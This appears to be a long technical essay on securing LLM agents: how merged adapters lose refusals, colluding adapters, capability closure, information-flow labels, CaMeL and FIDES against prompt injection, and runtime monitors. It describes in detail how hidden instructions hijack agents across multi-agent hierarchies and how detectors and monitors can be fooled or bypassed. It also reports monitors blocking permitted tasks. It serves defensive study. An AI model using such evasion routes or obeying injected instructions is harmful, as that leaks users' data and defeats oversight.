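| Merged by adding the A's and B's separately | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| TIES (drops small changes and resolves opposite signs) | 77.8% | 51.7% |
| Dropping small changes | 74.4% | 42.4% |
| DARE (drops changes at random and enlarges the rest) | 74.1% | 53.5% |

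The safety adapter alone failed to refuse 8.4% of harmful requests. Merging it with three others raised that to between 15.6% and 25.9%, depending on the merging method. The method that preserved the most refusals lost more than half of the programming ability, while refusals fell furthest under the method that was best at programming. All four adapters had equal weight, so some of the loss may come from diluting the safety adapter rather than from conflicts between adapters.

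Zhang and colleagues' own method, LoRI, fixes each adapter's A matrix at random values and trains only the B matrix, which makes the changes from different adapters nearly perpendicular. The merged LoRI model kept almost all of the programming ability and refused 86.6% of harmful requests. But a single LoRI safety adapter refused 92.8%, so merging nearly doubled the share of harmful requests that weren't refused, from 7.2% to 13.4%. Zhang and colleagues don't consider merging adequate where safety requirements are strict. They suggest training an adapter on safety first and then continuing to train a copy of it for each task.

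Merging can do less harm when the base model already refuses well. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi et al., 2026) added a maths adapter to three safety-trained models and gave each 400 harmful requests. Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 20% of them and Llama-3.1-8B with 17%. After merging, their rates fell to as low as 9% and 7%, although most of this apparent drop came from how the judges scored copyright requests. Mistral-7B complied with 48% before merging and at least 51% after. The four merging methods tested gave almost the same results, so the base model mattered much more than the method.

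Ma and colleagues also found that models with similar compliance rates on plain requests can differ widely in how well they resist pressure to comply. On 50 of the requests, merged Qwen and Llama models with the maths adapter both had fairly low compliance rates. With prompts designed to overcome refusals, Qwen's rates rose to between 28% and 38%, while Llama's stayed between 6% and 12%. The unmerged Qwen model's rate also rose, from 24% to 48%, so the merge hadn't created the weakness. Testing with plain requests alone wouldn't have revealed it either before or after merging.

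### Repairing a merge

Safety-aware merging tries to keep new skills while removing the part of the weight change that weakens refusals. Ma and colleagues compared each base model with a published version that no longer refuses to find directions in the weights associated with refusing. Before merging, they removed the part of the new task vector that lay in those directions.

Ma and colleagues tested this by merging in a model that does not refuse requests, as a builder might do unknowingly. An ordinary merge raised Qwen's compliance with harmful requests from 20% to 46%, and the repair lowered it to 18%. Llama's rate rose from 17% to 31%, and the repair lowered it to 18%. Neither model lost accuracy in maths. *SafeMERGE* (2025) works on whole layers, blending in a safe model's layers only where fine-tuning has weakened safety. When Ma and colleagues tried a version of that approach, it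 did about as well as their own method on plain requests.

The repair fails when the damage lies in other directions. A model stripped of its refusals by a different training method raised Qwen's rate to 47%, and the repair lowered it only to 45%. An adapter trained on ordinary, harmless instructions raised the rate to 28%, and it was 29% after the repair. Engineers should therefore test the repaired model as they would any other merged model.

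### Predicting behaviour from the weights

Engineers would need far fewer tests if they could recognise a dangerous adapter from its weights. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, built 38 adapters for one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, some deliberately trained towards harmful or unhelpful answers. A simple classifier using only weight statistics correctly separated healthy adapters from the others in a set of 11 not used to train it. Across 24 adapters, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests.

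The classifier failed completely on adapters made by a different method, giving all of them lower risk scores than any adapter made by the method used in its training data. The adapters from the different method produced gibberish, so nobody yet knows how the classifier would perform on working adapters from other methods. Ma and colleagues' scan has a similar weakness. It rated the model that raised Qwen's rate to 47% as no more suspicious than an ordinary maths adapter.

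Predicting how two adapters will combine is harder still. Zhu and colleagues found that simple summaries of the weights didn't predict how held-out pairs would interact. Knowing the tasks helped more. Before training adapters for summarisation and translation, they predicted which pairs would interact more strongly, and all eight comparisons were right when averaged across all the prompts. On programming prompts alone, only half were right, no better than guessing.

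### Fifty million pairs

Ordinary merging isn't the only risk, since an attacker can make adapters that pass safety tests singly but fail together. *Colluding LoRA* uses the example of a public collection with 10,000 adapters. Ruling out bad pairs there would mean testing

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

pairs. At 299 prompts each, enough to support a failure rate of at most 1% if none fail, that is about 15 billion replies. At one reply per second, it would take 1,000 machines nearly six months. Each new adapter would add another 10,000 pairs, and there are about 167 billion sets of three. Even with a combinatorial test design, which covers several pairs in each run, engineers would have to work out which adapters caused a failure.

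The shop's problem is much smaller. Its 10 refund-policy adapters and 6 house-style adapters form 60 useful pairs, which need 17,940 replies at 299 per pair.

### Restrict, test or switch

The shop's engineers can keep a list of approved adapter pairs and have the loading code reject anything else. The list should identify the exact adapter files, the base model, the strength of each adapter and the prompt template, because changing any of these gives a different model. This check guarantees that any loaded pair is on the list, but someone still has to establish that the pair is safe.

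The shop has to test the merged model. It can first measure safety margins for the 16 adapters separately, use them to predict the results for all 60 pairs, and discard the pairs whose predicted margins are too small. The engineers should then test the remaining pairs directly, because the predictions don't account for interactions between adapters. These tests should use the live template and include both harmful and harmless requests. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a merged model's safety can vary across areas of ability, so a single overall score isn't enough.

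The shop can instead switch adapters between two calls. The first call uses only the refund-policy adapter to decide the claim, and the second uses only the house-style adapter to write the reply. Tests of each adapter then stay valid for the inputs they covered, and a new house-style adapter can't change any decision, because the model doesn't load it until the decision is final. Tang and colleagues also recommend keeping adapters separate when a merge looks risky.

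Running each adapter in its own call adds a model call and another interface where information can be lost. The house-style adapter could also write a friendly reply that promises a refund the first call had refused. Ordinary code can prevent most of these errors by writing the sentence that states the decision and the amount, leaving only the rest of the reply to the model.

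## Choosing which tools to combine

An assistant's tools can be dangerous together even if its adapters are kept apart. The refund assistant has one tool that looks up records and another that sends email. With only the lookup tool, it could read a customer's address but not pass it on, and with only the email tool, it would have no confidential information to send. With both, it can email one customer's address to another. Testing each tool alone wouldn't reveal this problem, because neither tool has a bug.

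### Capabilities that appear only in combination

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes such cases with a capability hypergraph, where a capability is something the system can do. In an ordinary graph, an arrow from one capability to another means that having the first is enough to get the second. A hypergraph also allows rules that require several capabilities at once. In Spera's example, a travel assistant can find the best price only once it has the traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search.

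The shop's engineers could write these rules for the refund assistant:

| Rule | Needs | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record lookup | Customer data in the model's context |
| 2 | Email tool | A way to send text outside the shop |
| 3 | Customer data in the context and a way to send text outside | A leak of customer data (forbidden) |

The closure of a set of tools is everything the system can do once no more rules can fire. To compute it, an algorithm gives each rule a counter of missing preconditions. For the two tools together, it works like this:

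1. The counters for rules 1, 2 and 3 start at 1, 1 and 2.
2. The record lookup brings rule 1's counter to 0, so rule 1 fires and adds customer data in the context.
3. The email tool brings rule 2's counter to 0, so rule 2 fires and adds a way to send text outside.
4. Customer data in the context lowers rule 3's counter to 1.
5. The way to send text outside lowers it to 0, so rule 3 fires and adds the leak.

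A set of tools is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. With either tool alone, rule 3's counter stops at 1, so each tool is safe, but the pair is unsafe. Spera's main theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof is a smaller example of the same kind, with three capabilities and one rule.

The failure requires a rule with at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, two sets could not reach anything together that neither could reach alone. As with adapters, checking every pair isn't enough, because a rule can have three preconditions. For example, an outsider can direct a leak only if the assistant also has a tool that reads incoming email, which lets the outsider give the model instructions.

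### What the theorem rules out

Spera concedes that the mathematics isn't new. Logicians knew that rules with joint preconditions behave this way, and security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of privileges for decades. Spera presents the paper's contribution as applying these ideas to AI agents. Spera also discloses a provisional patent on the methods, and so has a financial interest in their adoption.

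The theorem shows that engineers can't establish the safety of a set of tools by checking each tool separately. They can still check the whole set quickly, because the closure algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the size of the rule list. With 100 capabilities and 500 rules of up to three preconditions each, it takes roughly 1,600 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

One check can also cover many combinations. Under these rules, removing a tool never lets the system do more, so if 40 tools are safe together, all of their roughly one trillion subsets are safe too. This doesn't hold for parts that protect the pipeline, such as the redactor. Removing it makes leaks more likely, and the hypergraph can't represent a part that takes capabilities away.

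Two of the paper's further claims are wrong, though the main theorem doesn't depend on them. Spera claims that a tool adds fewer new capabilities the more tools the system already has, and uses this to justify choosing tools one at a time. But in the paper's own three-capability example, the second capability adds only itself to an empty set, and adds both itself and the forbidden capability once the first is present. Spera also claims that deciding whether an unsafe set is minimal, meaning that removing any one member makes it safe, is computationally hard. It only requires running the closure once on the whole set and once with each member removed, which is 11 quick runs for ten tools. Listing every minimal unsafe set can be slow, because there may be exponentially many.

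Spera also looked for joint dependencies in 900 traces of tool use from two public benchmarks and found them in 42.6% (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). These are mostly ordinary cases in which one step needs the results of several others, and the study didn't count how many led to anything forbidden. The result therefore shows that rules with several preconditions are common, but not that dangerous combinations are. A program inferred the dependencies in ToolBench, and two people checked a tenth of the traces. Spera hadn't yet run a planned replication on two more benchmarks.

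The hard part is knowing every rule. Suppose the shop adds a tool that fetches a courier's tracking page from any web address. The model can put a customer's data in the address it requests, and whoever runs that website will receive it. Engineers who think of the tool as a way to read information may not write the rule "tracking tool adds a way to send text outside". Without that rule, the closure will wrongly show that the tracking tool and the record lookup are safe together.

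The closure is also too crude for tools the shop needs. The assistant has to read records and send email, and telling Ana about her own order isn't a leak. The engineers could limit the email tool to the address on the current order, but a reply to Ana could still include Ben's data. To allow useful emails and block leaks, the code has to track where the text in each email came from.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

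Information-flow control attaches labels to data and updates them as the data passes through the system. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels for secrecy and trust. A secrecy label can list the people who may read the data, and a trust label records whether an outsider could have written it.

When code combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both may read the result, and the result is trusted only if both pieces are.

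| Data | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's order record | Ana, staff | Trusted |
| Ben's order record | Ben, staff | Trusted |
| Ana's email | Ana, staff | Untrusted |
| Text based on Ana's record and email | Ana, staff | Untrusted |
| Text based on all three | Staff | Untrusted |

Code at the email tool blocks a message unless every recipient is on the text's list of readers. Ana can receive text based on her own record and email, but not text that also draws on Ben's record. This rule applies whatever the model writes and whatever led it to write it. The redactor has to recognise personal data, so it might miss "the woman who returned the blue pram". The label rule does not depend on wording, so it blocks that sentence if it came from a record other than the recipient's.

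A rule based on trust labels can protect actions such as payments by letting the payment tool run only if no untrusted data influenced the request. The secrecy rule alone would limit where an attacker could send data, but it wouldn't stop a hostile email from triggering a payment.

Labels are harder to apply to a language model, because code can't reliably tell which parts of the context influenced the reply. The safe choice is to give the reply the combined label of everything the model read. But if the model has read Ben's record, it then can't send Ana so much as "Thank you for your email". The trust rule would also block every refund, because every claim begins with an email from a customer. CaMeL and FIDES reduce this problem by hiding some of the data from the model that chooses the actions.

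### CaMeL plans before it reads

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes its two models and the interpreter that connects them:

1. The planning model reads the trusted user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the data that the program will handle.
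2. The interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and stores the results as variables.
3. When the program needs to interpret untrusted text, it sends the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. The interpreter stores that model's answer as another variable.
4. For each value, the interpreter records where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the security policy.

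In the refund assistant, the program might extract the claim from the email, look up the order, get a decision from the quarantined model, and pay or refuse. A hostile email can't add a step that sends the customer list to an attacker, but it could still cause the quarantined model to approve a bad claim. CaMeL limits which actions are possible and where data can go, but the shop still needs the refund limit.

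*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL maintained comparable task performance while stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data of simulated workplaces, banks and travel services.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) later tested CaMeL on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. Running CaMeL inside each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most of the additional failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent can't add a step after an unexpected result unless its program already allows for it.

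### FIDES hides data selectively

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose its next action after each result. It works as follows:

1. Code labels every message and tool result.
2. If showing a result to the model would make the context less trusted or more secret, code stores it as a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass that variable to another tool without seeing its contents.
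4. The model can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable in a fixed format, such as yes or no.
5. If the model does read the contents, the context takes on their label, which may rule out some later actions.
6. Code checks the labels on each proposed tool call before running it.

This lets engineers set separate rules for different parts of a call. For example, they can require that no untrusted data influence the choice of recipient but allow text from the web in the message.

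The fixed format limits how much untrusted text can influence the agent. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, too little to contain a new instruction, so a policy may allow it to affect an important action. However, 20 such answers together can distinguish about a million cases. Even one answer can be too much if it determines whether the refund assistant approves a claim, because a dishonest customer needs only that answer to be yes.

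Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. Without label rules, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES. With the rules on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted a few successes, but the researchers inspected them and judged that they weren't real violations. Since the rules alone stopped every attack, the advantage of hiding data is that the agent can still complete more tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

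| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

FIDES with rules scored 8 points higher on task completion than the ordinary agent with rules, but 34 points lower than the unprotected one. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, its lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew to 16 points. The paper's summary gives a loss of only 6.3%, but that figure is for o1 with the rules switched off, so it measures the difficulty of working with hidden data and doesn't count tasks the rules would block. The equivalent loss with GPT-4o was 23.7 points.

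A secure agent arguably should refuse some of the blocked tasks, such as reading a file and making whatever payment it describes. Others failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls, and better models should make fewer of those mistakes.

The result of zero successful attacks depended on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A shop can't do this, because it doesn't know in advance where an attacker will write. If it marks the "delivery instructions" field as trusted but customers can edit it, the rules will let a hostile instruction through.

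### Secure parts that leak when connected

Even perfect labels wouldn't stop every leak. Suppose the assistant emails the warehouse only when a customer's record contains a fraud warning. The warehouse staff would learn about the warning just by receiving the email, even if it were blank. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers data copied from one place to another but not what people can infer from the agent's choice of actions.

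A stricter property called noninterference requires that secrets have no effect on anything an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues consider it impractical for agents, because an agent that had read a secret could then use almost no tools whose effects outsiders can see.

Strict properties of this kind can also fail to compose. In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that two systems that each protect confidential information on their own can leak it when connected. To adapt his example to the shop, suppose service A receives confidential fraud reports and exchanges any number of confidential messages with service B. At the end of each day, A publishes whether the total number of its reports and messages is odd or even, and B publishes whether the number of messages is odd or even.

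A's announcement alone reveals nothing about the reports. If A publishes "odd", there could have been any number of reports, because the number of messages could have been odd or even. B's announcement alone reveals nothing about what A sent, because B could have sent any number of messages back. Suppose there were 3 reports and 4 messages. A publishes "odd", because the total is 7, and B publishes "even". Anyone who sees both announcements can work out that the number of reports was odd.

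The refund limit can't fail in this way, because you can check it one run at a time. If every run of the payment tool stays within the limit, connecting the tool to other parts can rule out some of those runs but can't create one that exceeds it. Secrecy, however, depends on the whole set of runs, because for each run there must be another with the same public output and a different secret. Connecting A and B rules out the runs in which they disagree about the number of messages, and A's secrecy depended on some of those.

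John McLean developed this explanation in the 1990s. McCullough himself proposed a stricter property, restrictiveness, which still holds when systems that have it are connected. Engineers who want to claim that outsiders can infer nothing need to use a property like this or analyze the connected system. The rule "No text based on Ben's record goes to Ana" is easier to compose, because code can check it in each run, provided that every part passes the labels on correctly.

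### Labels lost between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, found that agents can lose those labels even when each one runs CaMeL. They built a system in which a main agent directs a database agent and a notification agent, all using GPT-5.2. A user asked the main agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. In the database, the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

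The database agent and the main agent both handled the data correctly, storing it in variables that their planning models couldn't read. The main agent's program then inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its trusted user, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

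The researchers prove that the same route exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents if one has a tool that returns untrusted data and the agents can use tool results in their requests to each other. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and the receiving agent's planning model has no access to the variables' contents.

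On a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents crossed between agents in the way described. The 0.2% probably understates the danger, because the benchmark's attacks weren't designed to exploit this weakness. Most of the 12.9% came from two older models, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. That result is only limited evidence that GPT-5.5 would resist a determined attacker, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed.

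In the maintenance benchmark, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The proof assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency, but the current interpreter can miss some, for example when untrusted data determines whether the program assigns a value at all.

### CONTINUITY's conditions for joining controls

Labels can disappear between any two parts of a pipeline, including parts that are ordinary software. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which a policy check approves a payment to a merchant's nickname. An adapter, here software that converts requests from one format to another, then replaces the nickname with an attacker's account number and signs the result. The payment tool pays the attacker because the signature is valid and the type of action is approved. The signature proves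 which part produced the request, but not that the account belongs to the merchant.

Zheng and Yang list seven conditions that together prevent this kind of failure. Here they are for a £60 refund:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Authenticated origin | Someone with authority has signed a grant that allows refunds on this claim up to a stated amount |
| Compatible contracts | Earlier parts guarantee everything that each later part assumes |
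| Continuity | If a part changes a protected field, such as the account number, independent evidence shows that the change is valid |
| No added authority | No part can raise the limit, or treat the customer's text as trusted, without separate signed approval |
| Exact action | The permit specifies this amount, this account and this tool |
| Fresh permission | Just before paying, the payment tool confirms that the permit is current and unused |
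| No other route | Nothing can pay a refund without going through this check |

The compatible-contracts condition is the joining rule for contracts. Under this rule, each part can rely on the previous part's guarantee as a fact, and the other conditions cover the assumptions behind that reliance. In the nickname example, a trusted directory would have to sign the link between the merchant and the account. The adapter can't forge that signature, so the verifier would reject the attacker's account.

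The conditions still allow untrusted data to affect an action if a trusted checker has approved that use. Each approval covers one value in one field for one task. If the checker approves £60 from the customer's email as the refund amount, nobody can reuse that approval for £600 or for another claim.

Zheng and Yang prove that if all seven conditions hold, every protected action has a complete record that leads back to a valid grant, even if an attacker controls the model. They assume that the grant issuers, directory, verifier and payment tool are trustworthy. If the directory links the merchant to the wrong account, the system will pay the wrong account.

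A prototype was tested against 2,560 attacks, covering 20 variations of each of 32 fault types in four settings. None caused a harmful action. The prototype also completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for approval. A simpler design, which checked policy early and the exact action at the end but not the steps between, allowed 65.6% of the attacks. Removing checks one at a time from the full design showed which faults each one stopped. For example, without the check on where field values came from, attacks succeeded in 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting.

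The 2,560 attacks aren't a random sample of real ones, as Zheng and Yang acknowledge, so they don't support the failure rate of at most about 0.12% that such a sample would. Zheng and Yang wrote the faults themselves to match the checks, the 20 variations of each fault are nearly identical, and no language model took part. The results show that the program works as designed, but not how often it would stop real attackers or how many legitimate tasks it would obstruct in a working business. Both authors are founders of ZAST.AI, which developed the prototype.

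Speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle, since producing and checking the records took about 7 milliseconds per action, not counting network delays. The larger obstacle is writing a precise rule for every legitimate change a part can make. The prototype has such a rule only for looking up the address behind a nickname. A real pipeline might also convert currencies, reformat records and summarize text, and nobody has a precise rule for when a summary is faithful.

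The "no other route" condition has the same weakness as the capability rules. Zheng and Yang point out that email, web requests, a browser and a command line can all send the same data out. If the shop's engineers don't realise that the courier tracking tool can also send data out, they won't put a check on it. The data can then leave through the tracking page even though every proof about the email tool is correct.

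## Checking actions while the pipeline runs

A check has to run before the email goes out to stop a leak. A runtime monitor is software that inspects each proposed action and allows or blocks it before it takes effect. The refund limit is a small monitor that covers one tool and one running total. A general monitor covers every tool call in a session and can take earlier calls into account.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe the cycle that such monitors follow:

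1. The model proposes a tool call, and the monitor intercepts it before it runs.
2. The monitor works out the state that the call would lead to. The state is a record of everything the policy depends on, such as which claims staff have authorised.
3. If the policy permits that state, the tool runs and the monitor saves the new state. Otherwise the monitor discards it, the tool doesn't run, and the model receives an error message.

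If the session starts in a permitted state and each allowed call leads to another permitted state, it stays in permitted states. This holds for any model, prompt or adapter, but only under three conditions.

- **Every relevant action passes through the monitor.** If the assistant can also run shell commands, it could contact the bank directly, and the monitor would miss the refund.
- **The monitor's state matches reality.** If staff withdraw an authorisation just after the monitor reads the record, it will allow a refund that nobody now approves.
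- **The policy says what the shop means.** If it requires "an authorisation" without saying for which claim, one authorised claim allows refunds on all the others.

### Rules about the order of calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* introduces ContrAgent, a monitor that checks contracts covering a whole sequence of calls. Engineers write each contract's assumption and guarantee in temporal logic, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". These operators connect simple tests that code can run, such as whether a call goes to the refund tool or whether an amount exceeds £60.

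The monitor has to evaluate each rule before the session ends. Suppose the shop's rules are "no refund before authorisation" and "a confirmation after every refund".

| Proposed call | No refund before authorisation | A confirmation after every refund | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Not broken | Nothing owed | Allowed |
| Refund £60 | Would be broken permanently | Would owe a confirmation | Blocked |
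| Get authorisation from staff | Can no longer be broken | Nothing owed | Allowed |
| Refund £60 | Can no longer be broken | Confirmation pending | Allowed |
| None (the session ends) | Kept | Broken | Reported |

ContrAgent blocks a refund attempted before authorisation and removes it from its record of the session, because no later call could make up for it. A missing confirmation isn't yet a violation, since the assistant can still send one, so the contract stays active with an obligation pending. A monitor can't make the model carry out a required action, so ContrAgent reminds the model of the obligation at the end of the session, and the contract fails if the model still doesn't meet it.

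The table also shows a gap in the first rule. After one authorisation the rule can no longer be broken, so it permits any number of refunds on any order. The shop needs a stricter rule that compares each refund's order number with the one staff authorised. ContrAgent has a test for comparing fields in this way.

If an ordinary contract assumed valid data from the authorisation service, the assistant would no longer have to follow the rules once the service had a fault. ContrAgent therefore also blocks any event that permanently breaks an assumption, and reports whether the agent or its environment was responsible. It can withhold a bad tool result from the model, but it can't undo what the tool has already done.

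Contracts can also conflict with each other. ContrAgent checks for conflicts by testing whether any sequence of calls could satisfy all of them. This finds contracts that always contradict each other but can miss those that conflict only in some situations. For example, one rule might require the next call after a refund to email the customer, and another might require it to update the case file. The assistant can't obey both after a refund, but a session with no refunds satisfies both, so the contracts would pass the test.

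The researchers tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, each with a written procedure that permits or forbids the customer's request.

| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
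| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

With a weaker model, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent's advantage also grew with the number of rules. The prompted model completed only 18% of permitted tasks with ten or more rules, while ContrAgent completed at least 77%.

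These results show how well a monitor can work once someone has written the rules precisely. The researchers compiled their contracts from SOPBench, which supplies each procedure as an explicit graph of conditions. A shop would have to start from a policy written in prose.

In a second test, the researchers replayed recorded AgentDojo benchmark attacks on 22 models. Their contracts blocked actions whose target, such as an email address, came from a tool's output and wasn't legitimate for the task. This cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only changed the agent's written answer, which a monitor on tool calls doesn't check.

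The researchers took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a shop wouldn't have. A replay also can't show what an agent would try after being blocked. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent is based on.

### When the monitor is unsure

ContrAgent's tests return yes or no, as information-flow labels do, while a detector that checks text for confidential information usually returns a probability. Engineers can turn the probability into a yes or no with a threshold, but several risks just below the threshold can add up to a large one.

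Solko-Breslin and colleagues, most of them at Google, give an example in which an agent wants to send an outside service a request based on two messages. One contains revenue figures for an internal project, and the detector gives it a 45% chance of being sensitive. The other asks for a press release and gets 25%. With a threshold of 50% for each message, both pass. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is sensitive is

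1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.59.

If the two messages are never both sensitive, the probability that at least one is sensitive is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, the upper Fréchet bound. The monitor compares this worst case with a single limit for the whole action, so it blocks the request if the limit is 50%. That may be too cautious, because the true risk is 45% if the second message is sensitive only when the first one is.

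Longer runs need a more general method. Suppose an agent redacts file A, joins the result to file B and sends the combined file to a supplier. File A is sensitive with probability 90% and file B with probability 20%, and the redactor fails with probability 10%. The agent leaks data if file B is sensitive, or if file A is sensitive and the redactor fails.

To find the worst case exactly, the monitor lists every combination of these facts and treats the probability of each combination as an unknown. The unknowns can't be negative, must add up to 1 and must match the three known rates. The monitor then looks for the values that make a leak most likely. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve. One worst case is:

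| File A sensitive | Redactor fails | File B sensitive | Probability | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 10% | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | 20% | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | 60% | No |
| No | No | No | 10% | No |

The risk of a leak is therefore at most 30%. A monitor that assumed independence would calculate a risk of 27.2%, so if it blocked actions at 30%, it would let the file be sent.

The exact method soon becomes too slow, because 40 facts have about a trillion combinations. The researchers replace it with a semidefinite program, which keeps only the probability that each fact is true and the probability that both facts in each pair are true. With 40 facts, that is fewer than 900 numbers. Pairs are enough to express the rules, because a rule with more inputs can be split into steps with two inputs each.

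The program also requires the numbers to be such that no weighted sum of the facts has a negative average square. This consistency condition excludes some impossible cases, even when each pair of facts looks possible on its own. For example, three facts can't each be true half the time if no two are ever true together, because their probabilities would add up to 150%.

The method is only an approximation because some impossible cases also satisfy the conditions. But every real distribution satisfies them, so the program searches all the cases the exact method does, and possibly others. Its maximum can therefore be too high but never too low. The monitor may block an action that is within the limit, but it won't allow one whose worst-case risk exceeds it.

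The researchers tested the monitor on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. On the Intercode benchmark, with a risk limit of 20%, the monitor blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit, and no others. Sampling that assumed independence caught 60% of those actions, and separate thresholds caught about 72%. The calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

The perfect detection rate follows from the method, because the researchers counted an action as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk was over the limit. The useful finding is that the approximation blocked few actions unnecessarily. This finding applies only to short runs, since the researchers left out any with more than 12 facts and rules. They also generated the detector's probabilities at random, so the test doesn't show how many real leaks the monitor would stop.

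On long runs, the worst-case bound can become too loose to be useful. If an email draws on 50 messages that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the bound adds up to 100% and the monitor blocks the email. The monitor also needs a rule for how each tool passes on sensitive data, and nobody can write that rule in advance for a script that the agent writes during the task.

The assumption that attackers can't influence a detector's failures is a more serious problem. The worst case covers every way the errors could coincide, but it assumes the individual probabilities are correct. If an attacker rewords a confidential message so that the detector rates it at 1% instead of 45%, the monitor will use that wrong probability to calculate its bound.

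### Calls that carry a proof

Whoever writes a monitor's policy must work out in advance which calls are safe in every situation. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives most of this work to the agent. The parties agree on a contract that states what must remain true, and engineers describe what each tool can do. The agent must then attach to each call a proof that it keeps the contract. A program, the Airlock, works out the statement the agent must prove, checks the proof, and runs the tool only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, so the software that everyone must trust can stay small.

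In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family. It must spend at most €2,000 including fees, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7, and send the passport only to the consulate. Each proof must cover every state consistent with what the agent can see and every possible result of the tool call. If the agent knows only that it has spent between €900 and €1,000, it can prove that a booking capped at €1,000 is within the budget, but it can't prove this for a booking capped at €1,100.

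In an example session, the agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. Later, it tries to send the passport to a stranger, following instructions in a malicious email. Both calls violate the contract, so the agent can't prove that they comply, and the Airlock rejects them. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the prompt injection.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints hold from the moment it starts until it closes, whatever the agent does. The theorem has four assumptions:

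- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The description of each tool covers every state that the tool can really lead to, including outside changes while it runs.
- The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the constraints, and then never breaks them.
- The Airlock runs its algorithm as specified.

This theorem covers the state that the tools report. To protect the family's actual money and passport, the records must also stay accurate, the constraints must be sufficient, and the agent must have no other way to act. Any monitor needs much the same conditions. If a hotel charges a fee that the tool's description omits, the Airlock could accept a valid proof for a trip that exceeds the budget. Ciliberto and colleagues also point out that a contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match.

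They report no experiment, so nobody knows how often an agent could find the proofs in time. The theorem would also hold for an agent that never found a proof and so never booked anything. They recommend that any evaluation count completed tasks as well as violations.

### Safe actions and unfinished tasks

Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both safely and correctly. Engineers might object that such a monitor still leaves customers without help, but in the original study the completion rate was just as low without the blocking.

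*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and ran each task three times. The agents used one of two small open models. In the version with a verifier, the same model also received the policy and an instruction to approve or reject each proposed action. A task counted as safely completed if the final database was right and the agent had broken no rule on the way, for example by inventing data or changing an order without checking the customer's identity.

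| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
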